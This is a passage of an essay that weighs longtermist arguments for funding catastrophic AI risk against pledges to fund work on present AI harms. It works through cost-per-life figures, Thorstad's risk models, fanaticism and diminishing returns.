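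Another common reply is that hardly anybody calls other causes distractions from each other. Few people complain that reports about leaking school roofs distract from reports about hospital waiting lists, although both compete for news coverage and public money. Attention to one problem in a field often helps another, as when a story about one kind of medical error prompts reporters to look for others. The people who make this reply suspect that the real contest is over status, because the public may listen less to researchers who study bias if it comes to believe those who warn of extinction. A simpler explanation is that someone who thinks the extinction risk is imaginary will naturally call it a distraction.

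The reply has an exception, which its more careful defenders acknowledge. People who practise cause prioritisation compare causes by how much good an extra dollar or hour would do in each, so they do say that funding school roofs leaves less money for hospitals. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the debate, chooses its causes by this kind of comparison. The reply therefore works for newspapers and parliaments but is weakest when someone offers it on behalf of Coefficient Giving.

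### Comparative and absolute value

Greaves and MacAskill deny that they treat present suffering as unimportant, because their claims are comparative. An example that Torres uses against them in the 2021 Current Affairs essay illustrates this. One button saves a million living people. The other lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point when 10¹⁴ people are still to come, which is also worth a million lives (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶). Torres objects that Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin. Many people will share this objection, but the choice would be a coin flip only if Greaves and MacAskill gave the lives of living people some weight.

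Torres similarly quotes Bostrom's description of a disaster that destroys global civilisation but allows recovery as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* notes that Bostrom went on to suggest that perhaps we should view both this and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. He was comparing two enormous disasters, so we can't infer what he would say about a biased hiring system. But his suggestion does show that someone can rank one harm far below another and still take the lesser one seriously.

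Suppose a foundation has $10 million and follows premise 3, sending each dollar wherever it does the most expected good. A dollar spent on catastrophic risk does 4,000 units of good, and a dollar spent on auditing hiring software does 1. Spending $1 million on audits would do a million units of good for real people, but it would mean giving up 4 billion units, so the foundation funds no audits. With constant returns, it would fund none even if the ratio fell from 4,000 to 1.01, because only the ranking matters. It would therefore make the same grants as a foundation that thought audits were worthless.

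Bostrom drew a practical conclusion from the calculation, warning against frittering away scarce resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, called the phrase harsh.

Absolute value matters when the money would otherwise go to something worse. If a government paid for audits by cutting a wasteful subsidy, a longtermist who thinks audits do some good should be pleased. The comparative reply therefore works for someone whose pledge means that society should pay for both kinds of work, but not for a foundation that has promised a share of its own fixed budget.

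### Insincere or inconsistent

Suppose a foundation has made that promise and also follows premise 3. Its promise and its method conflict, but that alone doesn't make the promise insincere. A promise is insincere if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it. It is inconsistent if they intend to keep it but have also committed to something that rules it out. A manager who promises both a hiring freeze and a bigger team, for example, may not have noticed that the two conflict.

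Premise 4 applies only to a funder who knows about the conflict. A critic can establish inconsistency from published documents by comparing the pledge with the funder's account of how it chooses grants. Establishing insincerity requires evidence of what people inside the organisation knew and intended, such as a budget agreed before the pledge that allocated nothing to present harms. Even then, it may be hard to say who was insincere if the director who announced the pledge never compared the grants and the analyst who compared them never saw the announcement.

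An inconsistent funder can resolve the conflict by dropping the pledge or by no longer sending every dollar to the cause with the highest expected value. We can't tell from the conflict which it will choose. Torres concedes that some longtermists give to the global poor, and they have apparently chosen the second option, at least with some of their money. A critic can call them muddled, but their donations are evidence against the charge that they don't mean what they say.

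The innocent explanation becomes less plausible with time. Torres described the conflict in a widely read magazine in 2021, and AlgorithmWatch did so again in 2025. A funder who has read these criticisms and keeps repeating the pledge, without explaining how it fits the funder's method, can no longer say that nobody had noticed the conflict.

### Helping people now for the sake of the far future

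A funder could also keep the pledge because this serves its far-future aims. It might want allies, since groups that fight discrimination support many of the same AI laws as groups that fear extinction. It might worry that a reputation for ignoring living people would drive away staff and donors. Or it might want to learn from present failures, because people who have audited hiring software for bias may be better prepared to audit more capable systems for worse faults.

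Such a funder intends to pay and does pay, so its promise about money is sincere, but its stated reasons may not be. If it says that people harmed by AI deserve help, but privately values the grant for the goodwill it earns, it has misled its audience about why it gives and how long it will continue, since the grants stop once the allies are no longer useful. Torres attributes this attitude to the ideology, in which present suffering matters only to the extent that relieving it benefits the far future.

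An idea from within effective altruism gives critics a good answer to the instrumental defence. In a 2016 essay, the physician Gregory Lewis imagined an opera lover who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his companion says that she cares more about human welfare, he replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. Lewis called this "suspicious convergence". The option that ranks highest on one measure is likely to be less exceptional on another, even if the two are related. When somebody's favourite cause ranks highest on both, the most likely explanation is that they haven't looked hard enough at the alternatives.

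Greaves and MacAskill cite this warning about bednets, and it applies equally to grants for present AI harms. At a ratio of 4,000, a near-term project that does 1 unit of good per dollar for people alive now is justified under premise 3 only if it also does at least 3,999 units for the far future as a side effect. A grant meant to help rejected job applicants would therefore have to do 99.975% as much for the far future as the best grant anyone could design for that purpose.

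That would be a remarkable coincidence if funders picked projects at random, but a funder could look through hundreds of projects on present harms and choose the two or three with the largest effects on the far future, perhaps limits on AI surveillance. It would then be claiming only that some such project does well on both measures. The goodwill from a gift can also be worth more than the gift. Suppose a foundation with $100 million gives $1 million to groups working on present harms, and the resulting alliances make its remaining $99 million 2% more effective. The result is worth 99 × 1.02 = 100.98, compared with 100 if it gives them nothing. But if a second million brings no more goodwill, the result falls to 98 × 1.02 = 99.96. Reasoning like this can justify a small gift, but premise 4 is about more than a token share.

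Longtermists could justify a much larger share if present harms themselves led to catastrophe. Loi and colleagues describe one such path, in which human rights violations erode democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and nobody can deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as catastrophe from misaligned AI and think longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, though they say the claim needs empirical research. If they are right, a longtermist who calculated properly would fund a good deal of the human rights work that AlgorithmWatch favours. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the longtermist method cannot recognise present harms as comparably important. They could answer that the method would treat these harms as important only because they cause something else, and many people harmed by AI would find that inadequate.

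### Duties outside the calculation

Someone might instead make the pledge because they think they owe it to the people harmed, regardless of the expected value totals. Most of us accept some duties like this. For example, parents pay for a child's school lunch without comparing it with the expected value of funding asteroid research.

Loi and colleagues appeal to rights that work as side-constraints, the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however worthy. Such a right against discrimination forbids a company to use a biased hiring system, but it doesn't oblige an uninvolved foundation to pay for an audit. The foundation would need a separate duty to act. It might have one if it had profited from the company and owed something in repair, or if it had promised the money, since people who promise money generally owe it even after they find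 a better use for it.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument about duties is meant to limit replies of this sort. They argue that even people who reject the view that everyone must always do the most good still consider how much is at stake. Most of us, for example, would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a stranger's life. If so, a duty that outweighs a small gain elsewhere may not outweigh an enormous one, and on their figures the gain from spending on catastrophic AI risk is enormous. A foundation that merely feels it ought to do something for the victims of biased software would have to show that this duty is strong enough to outweigh a gain of that size.

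Loi and colleagues reply that the argument misrepresents how such duties work. In their view, it treats people as containers of value to be added up, whereas a Kantian regards each person as an end in themselves, whose moral worth can't be summed with that of others. This is a serious objection to letting trillions of possible lives outweigh a duty to someone alive, but it doesn't show that a donor must spend money on present AI harms. Kant thought that the duty to help others leaves us considerable freedom to choose whom we help, so a Kantian foundation could choose to work on pandemics.

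Greaves and MacAskill's principle also permits more than the collapse argument does. Its exception for serious moral constraints might well cover a promise already made. And because it requires only a near-best choice, a foundation that allows itself a 10% margin could promise a tenth of its budget to work on present AI harms and keep that promise every year without violating the principle.

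## Whether the case for reducing catastrophic risk needs astronomical numbers

According to premise 1 of the collapse argument, a funder supports work on catastrophic AI risk because of longtermism. But an AI disaster might kill everyone alive, and a funder could want to prevent that simply for their sake, without estimating how many others might live in the next million years.

Karnofsky gives roughly this reason in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, where he writes that risks such as advanced AI matter mostly because they are "really, really big and really, really neglected". He would still think them worth focusing on if he estimated that they might affect far fewer people. He is less sure that anyone should work on the risks if they were very small, and he has mixed feelings about treating a good life that would otherwise never have existed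 as equal to a death prevented. So at least one of the people who shaped the largest funder's priorities doesn't reason in the way premise 1 describes. Whether his reason is good enough depends on the numbers for people alive today.

### Counting only people alive today

On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, those numbers favour bednets. Their $1 billion removes 1% of a 0.1% risk, an absolute reduction of 0.001%. With 8 billion people alive:

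0.001% × 8 billion = 80,000 lives per $1 billion, or $12,500 a life.

Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so they do three times as much good per dollar. But the 0.1% is deliberately low. The median in the surveys that Greaves and MacAskill cite is 5%. If the risk is that high and $1 billion still averts 1% of it, the same money saves 4 million lives at $250 each, 16 times as many as bednets would save. The two causes are equally cost-effective at a risk of about 0.3%.

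The benefit ratio is no longer astronomical, but it can still heavily favor one side, and it still depends on the unsupported guess about what $1 billion achieves. To rank AI safety above nets, someone who accepts the 5% risk would have to believe that $1 billion reduces that risk by at least 1/1,600 of its size.

These figures also overstate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. A catastrophe as bad as extinction needn't kill everyone, since a permanent dictatorship might leave most people alive. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also points out that other people will gradually replace those alive today over the century. If the number of people alive today falls steadily to zero over 100 years and the risk is spread evenly over that time, on average only half of them will still be alive when a catastrophe happens, so the cost of saving a life rises from $250 to $500. Those still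 alive will also be older, with fewer years to lose than the young children who benefit most from nets. This correction is smaller if the danger is only a few years away, as many of the forecasts Häggström describes suggest.

The comment was a reply to Eli Lifland, who roughly compared causes in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. He found that, without counting future people, work on existential risk was about as cost-effective as the best near-term work. He concluded that anyone who gives existential risk strong priority may need to care about future people. His range for general work on existential risk, $125 to $1,250 per life, is weaker evidence than it looks because, as another commenter noticed, it came from a proposal about what funders should be willing to pay, which doesn't show that anyone can save lives at that price.

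Lifland also thought it somewhat dishonest to recruit people with an argument about present lives alone when it was so unclear that the argument worked. Similarly, a foundation that privately relies on arguments about the far future but publicly mentions only people alive today is hiding its reasons, however much it spends on present AI harms.

### The test that governments use

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think that people alive today provide reason enough for a large increase in spending, at least by governments. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. (The 2024 working paper lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy.)

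They begin with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. On these assumptions, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

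The rest of the calculation is as follows:

1. A package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear safeguards and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 lives.
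3. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million, based on how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The lives are therefore worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

On these assumptions, which Shulman and Thornley regard as cautious, the package passes the cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive now. With a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

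Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the longtermist one, which they say "overshoots". A government that thought the loss of future generations overwhelmingly bad would have reason to cut pensions, medical care and the arts to reduce risk slightly, and voters would remove it. They also think little would be lost by following the ordinary test, because the measures that reduce existential risk most already pass it. The main exception is refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, which fail it because they would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for refuges to the extent that citizens want them. If Americans were willing to give $5 each a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

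The longtermist argument may not overshoot. A person can think that extinction would be uniquely bad without thinking that preventing it justifies any sacrifice, just as people who value a child's safety highly still let the child cross the road. The larger gap is empirical. Shulman and Thornley support the reduction of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This clarifies the claim but gives no evidence for it. If the reduction were 0.06 percentage points, the benefit on their cautious assumptions would be about $388 billion, and the package would fail a cost-benefit test if it cost the full $400 billion. AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the package, and they don't separately estimate what that part would achieve.

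For a foundation, the main difficulty is that it can save lives for far less money than a government can. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million lives worldwide, so if the package cost $400 billion, each life might cost as much as $80,000. That is 20 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. Even if the package eliminated the entire 1.85% risk, each life would still cost about $4,300, assuming 5 billion deaths per catastrophe.

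A foundation might do better by persuading a government to pay. Suppose it spends $100 million on advocacy and raises the chance that the United States adopts the package by one percentage point. That would save 50,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 of the foundation's money per life. Shulman and Thornley recommend this kind of advocacy to longtermists, but the one-point figure here is only an illustration, and a real campaign's effect would be very hard to measure.

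### If the risk stays high

A funder who does count future people won't necessarily reach an astronomical total. Thorstad shows why in *High risk, low reward* (2023) with a simple model from Ord. It assumes that each century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, that the chance of extinction is *r* in every century, and that nothing of value happens after extinction.

Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the risk, in each century, that humanity does not survive it. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* now, an expected (1 − *r*)*v* from the next century, (1 − *r*)²*v* from the one after, and so on, for a total of *v*/*r*. Surviving this century is therefore worth five centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and 1,000 centuries if it is 0.1%.

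Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*, so the gain is:

(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*.

Cutting this century's risk by a given proportion is worth the same however high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but humanity probably won't last as long afterwards. Removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

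Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI is an absolute reduction rather than a fraction. An absolute reduction *a* is worth *a* × *v*/*r*, which gets smaller as the risk gets larger. With their 0.001% reduction, a total risk of 20% and 10 billion lives per century:

0.00001 × 10 billion ÷ 0.2 = 500,000 lives per $1 billion, or $2,000 a life.

This is about twice as good as spending the same money on bednets, which would save 250,000 lives. If the total risk is 2%, the figure rises to 5 million lives, and at 0.2% it rises to 50 million. So for a given absolute reduction in risk, the higher someone thinks the risk is this century, the weaker their grounds for claiming an astronomical benefit.

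Thorstad tries several changes that might restore a large number. One is to assume that later centuries are worth more than this one, for example because more people are alive. At a 20% risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of *v* if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of that number, and 60.5*v* if it grows with the cube. Another change is to assume that an action lowers the risk in every future century, but a permanent cut of a tenth is then worth only five-ninths of *v*.

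Saving a century of 10 billion lives would still be enormously valuable, and a tenth of that is a billion lives. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, but he disputes that it has to be astronomically more valuable than reducing poverty.

### If the risk falls

Many people who think the risk is high now expect it to drop later. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous stretch, when a civilisation has powerful technology but hasn't learned to control it, the "time of perils". Suppose it lasts *N* centuries at risk *r*, after which the risk falls to a lower level, *s*. Thorstad's formula for the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* becomes:

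*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v* × (1 − *s*)/*s*.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous period, which is always less than *f* × *v*. The rest is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining perilous ones and by the value of the safe period. This can be very large if safety comes soon and is nearly complete. For a 10% cut when the present risk is 20%, the gains in centuries of human life are:

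| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If two perilous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion would save about 80 million lives, 320 times as many as bednets would. For that ratio to return to 4,000, the smallest they give for AI, the later risk would have to be about 0.008% per century, one 2,500th of the present level.

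Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting such a fall in risk and finds none convincing. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser, and Ord includes unity among the virtues it might acquire. Thorstad replies that a world government would have only 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, so it would have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk. That is far less than the argument requires. Compared with China or India, which each have more than 15% of the world's population, it would have less than seven times as much reason.

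Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model provides a better reason. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that consumption is the source of danger in the model, whereas most people worried about AI or engineered pandemics blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

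The last hope is that settling other planets would protect humanity from a disaster on one of them. This would help against asteroids, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI system able to control the whole Earth.

In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that matters most here, which is that advanced AI itself might end the time of perils. It might do this, for instance, by putting civilisation under the control of a single system capable of managing the other risks. A funder that expects AI either to destroy humanity or to make it much safer can accept the rest of the paper and still believe the perilous period will be short.

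Thorstad also shows only that the case for a steep fall in risk is inconclusive, and an expected value calculation doesn't need a conclusive one. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 10% chance that it drops to 0.1% after two centuries. The $1 billion then saves about 8.5 million lives in expectation, 34 times as many as bednets would, and almost all of those come from the 10% chance that the risk drops. His argument therefore lowers the ratio much less for people who are unsure whether the risk will stay high than for those who are confident that it will.

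### Effects that fade or that nobody can predict

An action can also lose its effect while humanity survives. Suppose spending $1 billion makes a good future more likely, but in each later century some other event has a 1% chance of cancelling that effect. The benefit then lasts 100 centuries on average, instead of the 10,000 in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, and the benefit ratio for AI falls from 4,000 to 40. If the chance is 10% per century, the ratio is 4, and at 50% bednets do slightly better.

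Using models of this kind, the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism holds if people simply maximise expected value, because humanity might spread through space and the benefits might last an extremely long time. On some reasonable views about the future, though, this result depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

Eric Schwitzgebel, also a philosopher, is more sceptical. He argues that nobody can justifiably believe that anything we do now would have more than a negligible good effect a billion years from now. He thinks we can't even be confident that a nuclear war would make things worse on that timescale. And if we could guess which actions would help, the chance of success would still shrink to almost nothing as uncertainty compounded over the centuries.

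Greaves and MacAskill accept that we are clueless about many long-run effects. A shopping trip might change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later, but we have no reason to think that staying at home would turn out better or worse. They think these unknown effects cancel out when we compare the two choices. Funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it "overly pessimistic" to insist that it is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

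Greaves and MacAskill also discuss the harder case of a medieval person who wanted to help the far future. That person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without realising how much science would matter, and we may be making a similar mistake. They answer that a rational choice depends on what people know when they make it, so the possibility of an unknown consideration is one more uncertainty to include in the estimate. This defends the medieval person's rationality, but it doesn't show that their estimate was any good. Greaves and MacAskill are also less sure of their case if a rational person should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The range might include values at which AI safety does less good than bednets, and then neither would clearly be better.

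A near-term project could have lasting effects too. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden point out that in standard economic models, how many children people have depends on capital per worker, not on total population. If a donor saves lives and adds enough capital to support the people saved, the population may stay larger permanently. They put the cost at about $45,000 per life, with $5,000 going to bednets and $40,000 to capital. If there are 10²⁴ future lives, $100 spent this way gains about 275 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for AI is one trillion, so the ratio between AI spending and the near-term project falls from 40 trillion to about 4.

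Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend the scheme, which works only if their model of fertility holds indefinitely. But it shows how much of the original gap came from counting the far-future effects of one project and ignoring those of the other. It gives less support to work on present AI harms, since auditing hiring software, for example, is unlikely to make the population permanently larger.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

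In several of these replies, a small chance of a vast future outweighs everything else, which invites the charge of fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which one option saves 1,000 people for certain and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, 1,000 times that of the certain option, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let 1,000 people die. Most of us think it is at least permissible to save the thousand.

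Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of success than the one before and a much larger prize. Suppose the first saves 1,000 people for certain, and each step multiplies the number saved by ten and lowers the chance of success by 1% of its previous value. Every step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of success is one in a trillion. Anyone with consistent preferences who prefers the first gamble to the last must refuse at least one step. They would then be turning down ten times as many lives because of a barely noticeable drop in the odds, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity.

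Another problem with a simple rule against fanaticism, such as ignoring any chance below one in a million, is that the result depends on how the spending is divided. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $1 billion programme has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, so the rule allows it. But if the programme is split into 1,000 grants of $1 million, each grant has a one-in-100-million chance, and a funder who applied the rule to each would reject them all.

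Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that their argument withstands the objection that it relies on very small probabilities. They note that people take precautions against risks of about one in a million, for example by wearing a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride. A society that spends billions on AI safety has a better chance than that of preventing a catastrophe, but an individual donor who gives $10,000 may not.

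This defence covers the chance that the money prevents a catastrophe, but the size of the future depends on a separate chance, that of settling the Solar System. The low estimate of 10¹⁸ lives needs that chance to be only one in a billion. A funder who ignores chances that small goes back to 10¹⁴ lives and a ratio of 4,000, but can still count a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of settling the Solar System can't lower the total this way, because a 1% chance is too large to dismiss as fanatical.

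### What a funder gives up by accepting these replies

Suppose a $1 million audit stops a faulty system from wrongly cutting off benefits to 10,000 people, and saving a life is worth 60 years of healthy life. The table shows how bad each wrongful decision would have to be, in lost healthy years, for the audit to do as much good as the alternative.

| Alternative use of the money | Cost per life | Loss per person that the audit must prevent |
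|---|---|---|
| AI safety, present lives only, 0.1% risk | $12,500 | 6 months |
| Bednets | $4,000 | 18 months |
| AI safety, constant total risk of 20% | $2,000 | 3 years |
| AI safety, present lives only, 5% risk | $250 | 24 years |
| AI safety, two perilous centuries, then 0.1% risk | $12.50 | 480 years |
| AI safety, 10¹⁴ future lives | $1 | 6,000 years |

No audit on this scale could compete in the last two rows, since nobody lives long enough to lose 480 years. Only a funder who uses the figures in the first four rows needs to find out what the audit would achieve, because losing an income can make someone lose their home or health, and a very good audit might prevent losses of several months or years.

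A funder that relies on the lower figures can therefore sincerely promise to consider present AI harms. It can also fund both kinds of work if their returns are close. But it can no longer say that catastrophic risk outranks everything else regardless of the details. If it counts only present lives and thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is below 0.3%, it should prefer bednets to AI safety unless it has reason to think that $1 billion averts more than 1% of that risk. The audit would then have to outperform bednets too, and under premise 3 a project that comes a close second still receives nothing as long as returns stay constant.

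## Neglectedness and diminishing returns

Returns rarely stay constant, because the first researchers in a new field can take the easiest and most useful problems, leaving harder or less important ones to those who join later. If work on catastrophic AI risk follows this pattern, each further dollar does less good, and at some point a funder should start paying for something else. Premise 2 of the collapse argument is that the benefit ratio stays astronomical however much the funder has already spent, which would mean the funder never reaches that point.

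### The good done by the next dollar

Effective altruists usually compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, a framework that Karnofsky developed around 2013. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses the terms "scale" and "solvability" for the first two. The organisation gives career advice, so it also considers personal fit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, later defined the three factors so that people could multiply them:

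- **Importance:** the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability:** the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
- **Neglectedness:** the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar provides.

Multiplying a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done by an extra dollar. Suppose that solving 1% of a problem saves 1,000 lives and that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of it. If the field receives $100 million a year, another $1 million is a 1% increase and saves 100 lives. If it receives $2 billion, the same $1 million is a 0.05% increase and saves five.

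Funders can therefore reply to the collapse argument without mentioning the far future. A foundation might consider present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk equally important and equally tractable, while other people spend $2 billion on the first and $100 million on the second. The foundation's $500 million would do the most good if all of it went to catastrophic risk, which would still have only $600 million. The foundation would then spend nothing on present harms, although it thinks they matter just as much, and society as a whole would spend over three times as much on them as on catastrophic risk.

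A lopsided budget is therefore weak evidence of what a funder cares about. But this reply doesn't help a foundation that promised to spend a share of its own money on present harms, and any foundation that uses it must also adjust its spending when other funders change theirs. If they cut their spending on present harms to $400 million, the foundation should give $100 million to present harms and $400 million to catastrophic risk, which brings each to $500 million.

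*Against neglectedness*, an essay on 80,000 Hours' method, objects that the framework ignores how quickly returns diminish, even though the importance of neglectedness depends entirely on that rate. The essay also points to causes where progress does little good until the work is complete. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, for example, and a half-developed method for controlling a superhuman AI system might be no better. In such a field, the last dollar could do more good than the first, and a crowded cause could be the better choice. Anyone who can estimate directly what the next grant would achieve doesn't need to know how many others are funding the cause.

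### How returns divide a budget

Suppose a funder has $1 billion to divide between work on catastrophic AI risk and work on present AI harms. If returns are constant, the whole sum goes to whichever does more good per dollar.

People who expect diminishing returns often assume that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. Going from $100 million to $200 million then does as much good as going from $1 million to $2 million. An extra dollar does half as much good each time spending doubles. The three-factor formula implies this pattern if tractability stays constant as a field grows.

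Let *x* be the money for catastrophic risk, *y* the money for present harms, and *n* the weight of the first relative to the second. The total good is:

*n* × ln *x* + ln *y*.

The next dollar does *n*/*x* units of good for catastrophic risk and 1/*y* for present harms. If one of these is larger, the funder does more good by moving money to that side. At the best split they are equal, so *x* = *n* × *y*, and the two sides receive money in proportion to their weights. Present harms get $1 billion ÷ (*n* + 1).

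The table uses the three benefit ratios for AI from Greaves and MacAskill's calculation as weights. Its last column shows how steeply returns would have to fall for the funder to give present harms a fifth of the budget.

| Benefit ratio | Present harms' share of $1 billion, logarithmic returns | Fall in the value of the next dollar per doubling, for a 20:80 split |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | $250,000 | to 1/63 |
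| 4 × 10⁷ | $25 | to 1/6,300 |
| 4 × 10¹³ | 1/400 of a cent | to 1/6,300,000 |

In a 20:80 split, present harms receive $200 million and catastrophic risk receives $800 million, which is two doublings. Those doublings have to remove the entire advantage *n*, so if each one divides the value of the next dollar by the same factor, that factor must be the square root of *n*. When *n* is 4,000, the factor is about 63, whereas logarithmic returns give a factor of only 2.

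These figures are illustrative, because a benefit ratio isn't the same as a weight. The ratio compares the value of the next dollar on each side at current spending levels, while the formula's weights compare it at equal spending. If catastrophic risk had been receiving a tenth as much as the near-term cause, a ratio of 4,000 would correspond to a weight of 400, and present harms would get about $2.5 million. The ratio also uses bednets as the near-term cause, and they may do much more good per dollar than work on present AI harms. And the formula treats the first dollar spent on anything as almost infinitely valuable, which is the only reason present harms get even a fraction of a cent under the largest ratio.

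### How much spending would close the gap

Another way to test premise 2 is to calculate how much spending on catastrophic AI risk would bring the benefit ratio down to 1, where an extra dollar does equal good on either side. Suppose the ratio was 4,000 when catastrophic AI risk received $100 million a year. If returns on that side are logarithmic and near-term returns stay constant, the ratio reaches 1 when spending has grown 4,000 times, to $400 billion a year. That is an enormous sum for one cause, but less than half a percent of world output. If the ratio was instead 4 × 10⁷, spending would have to reach $4 quadrillion a year, more than 30 times world output.

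So whether premise 2 holds under logarithmic returns depends mostly on how many future people the funder counts. Greaves and MacAskill don't defend the premise. In a footnote, they call neglectedness "crucial" to their argument and say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of world output already went to the most valuable long-term projects. They claim only that the world now spends far too little on such projects.

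Their uncertainty is reasonable on these assumptions. Ten percent of world output is roughly $12 trillion, or 120,000 times $100 million. Logarithmic returns would reduce the three ratios to about 0.03, 330 and 330 million. At the smallest ratio, the next dollar would do 30 times as much good if spent on bednets rather than AI safety. At the other two, spending on the far future would still do more good.

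Returns can fall much faster than this, as Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid figures show. Finding the large asteroids left after NASA's survey would make total spending about 18 times larger, and the good done per dollar would fall by a factor of more than 1,600, or roughly six each time spending doubles. The drop is this steep because the survey had already found nearly all the large asteroids. It's much less clear that anyone could finish work on AI safety, and even a factor of six is far below 63.

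Greaves and Tarsney contrast a minimal longtermism, which might redirect less than 2% of world output, with an expansive one, on which far-future projects would remain the best use of money even after receiving more than half of it. They think the standard argument supports only the minimal version, because it relies on estimates of what money achieves at roughly today's spending, which don't show how fast returns fall as spending grows.

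Greaves and Tarsney also assume logarithmic returns, for want of a better model. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that scientific knowledge grows with the logarithm of the resources invested in it. Cotton-Barratt argued that something similar holds over a middle range of spending, both for a problem of unknown difficulty and for a field with many separate problems. Greaves and Tarsney consider the case for this model far from conclusive.

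In Greaves and Tarsney's example, the world spends 0.001% of its output, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk. They compare the next dollar spent that way with a dollar given to someone who lives on about $500 a year. If the first dollar does 10 times as much good as the second, the world should spend just under 0.25% of its output on existential risk. If it does 4,000 times as much, the share rises to half, and at 10,000 times it is about 71%. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists put the ratio at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more, and they think there are reasonable grounds for both.

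The percentages are so high partly because the model shares out the remaining income equally. Nobody in the model is then poor, so an extra dollar of consumption does much less good than it does today. No foundation can equalize incomes, and while some people still live on $500 a year, it should compare its grants with helping them. With that comparison, a ratio of 10 would fall to 1 when the world spent $10 billion a year on existential risk, rather than the roughly $250 billion it would take if income were shared equally.

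Greaves and Tarsney also describe two societies that have shifted a great deal of money towards improving the far future. In one, most people work in asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism and live on rice and beans. In the other, specialised projects run into diminishing returns early, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are things people want anyway, such as competent government, good education and prosperity. Greaves and Tarsney find the first society somewhat less plausible, since people would burn out or rebel.

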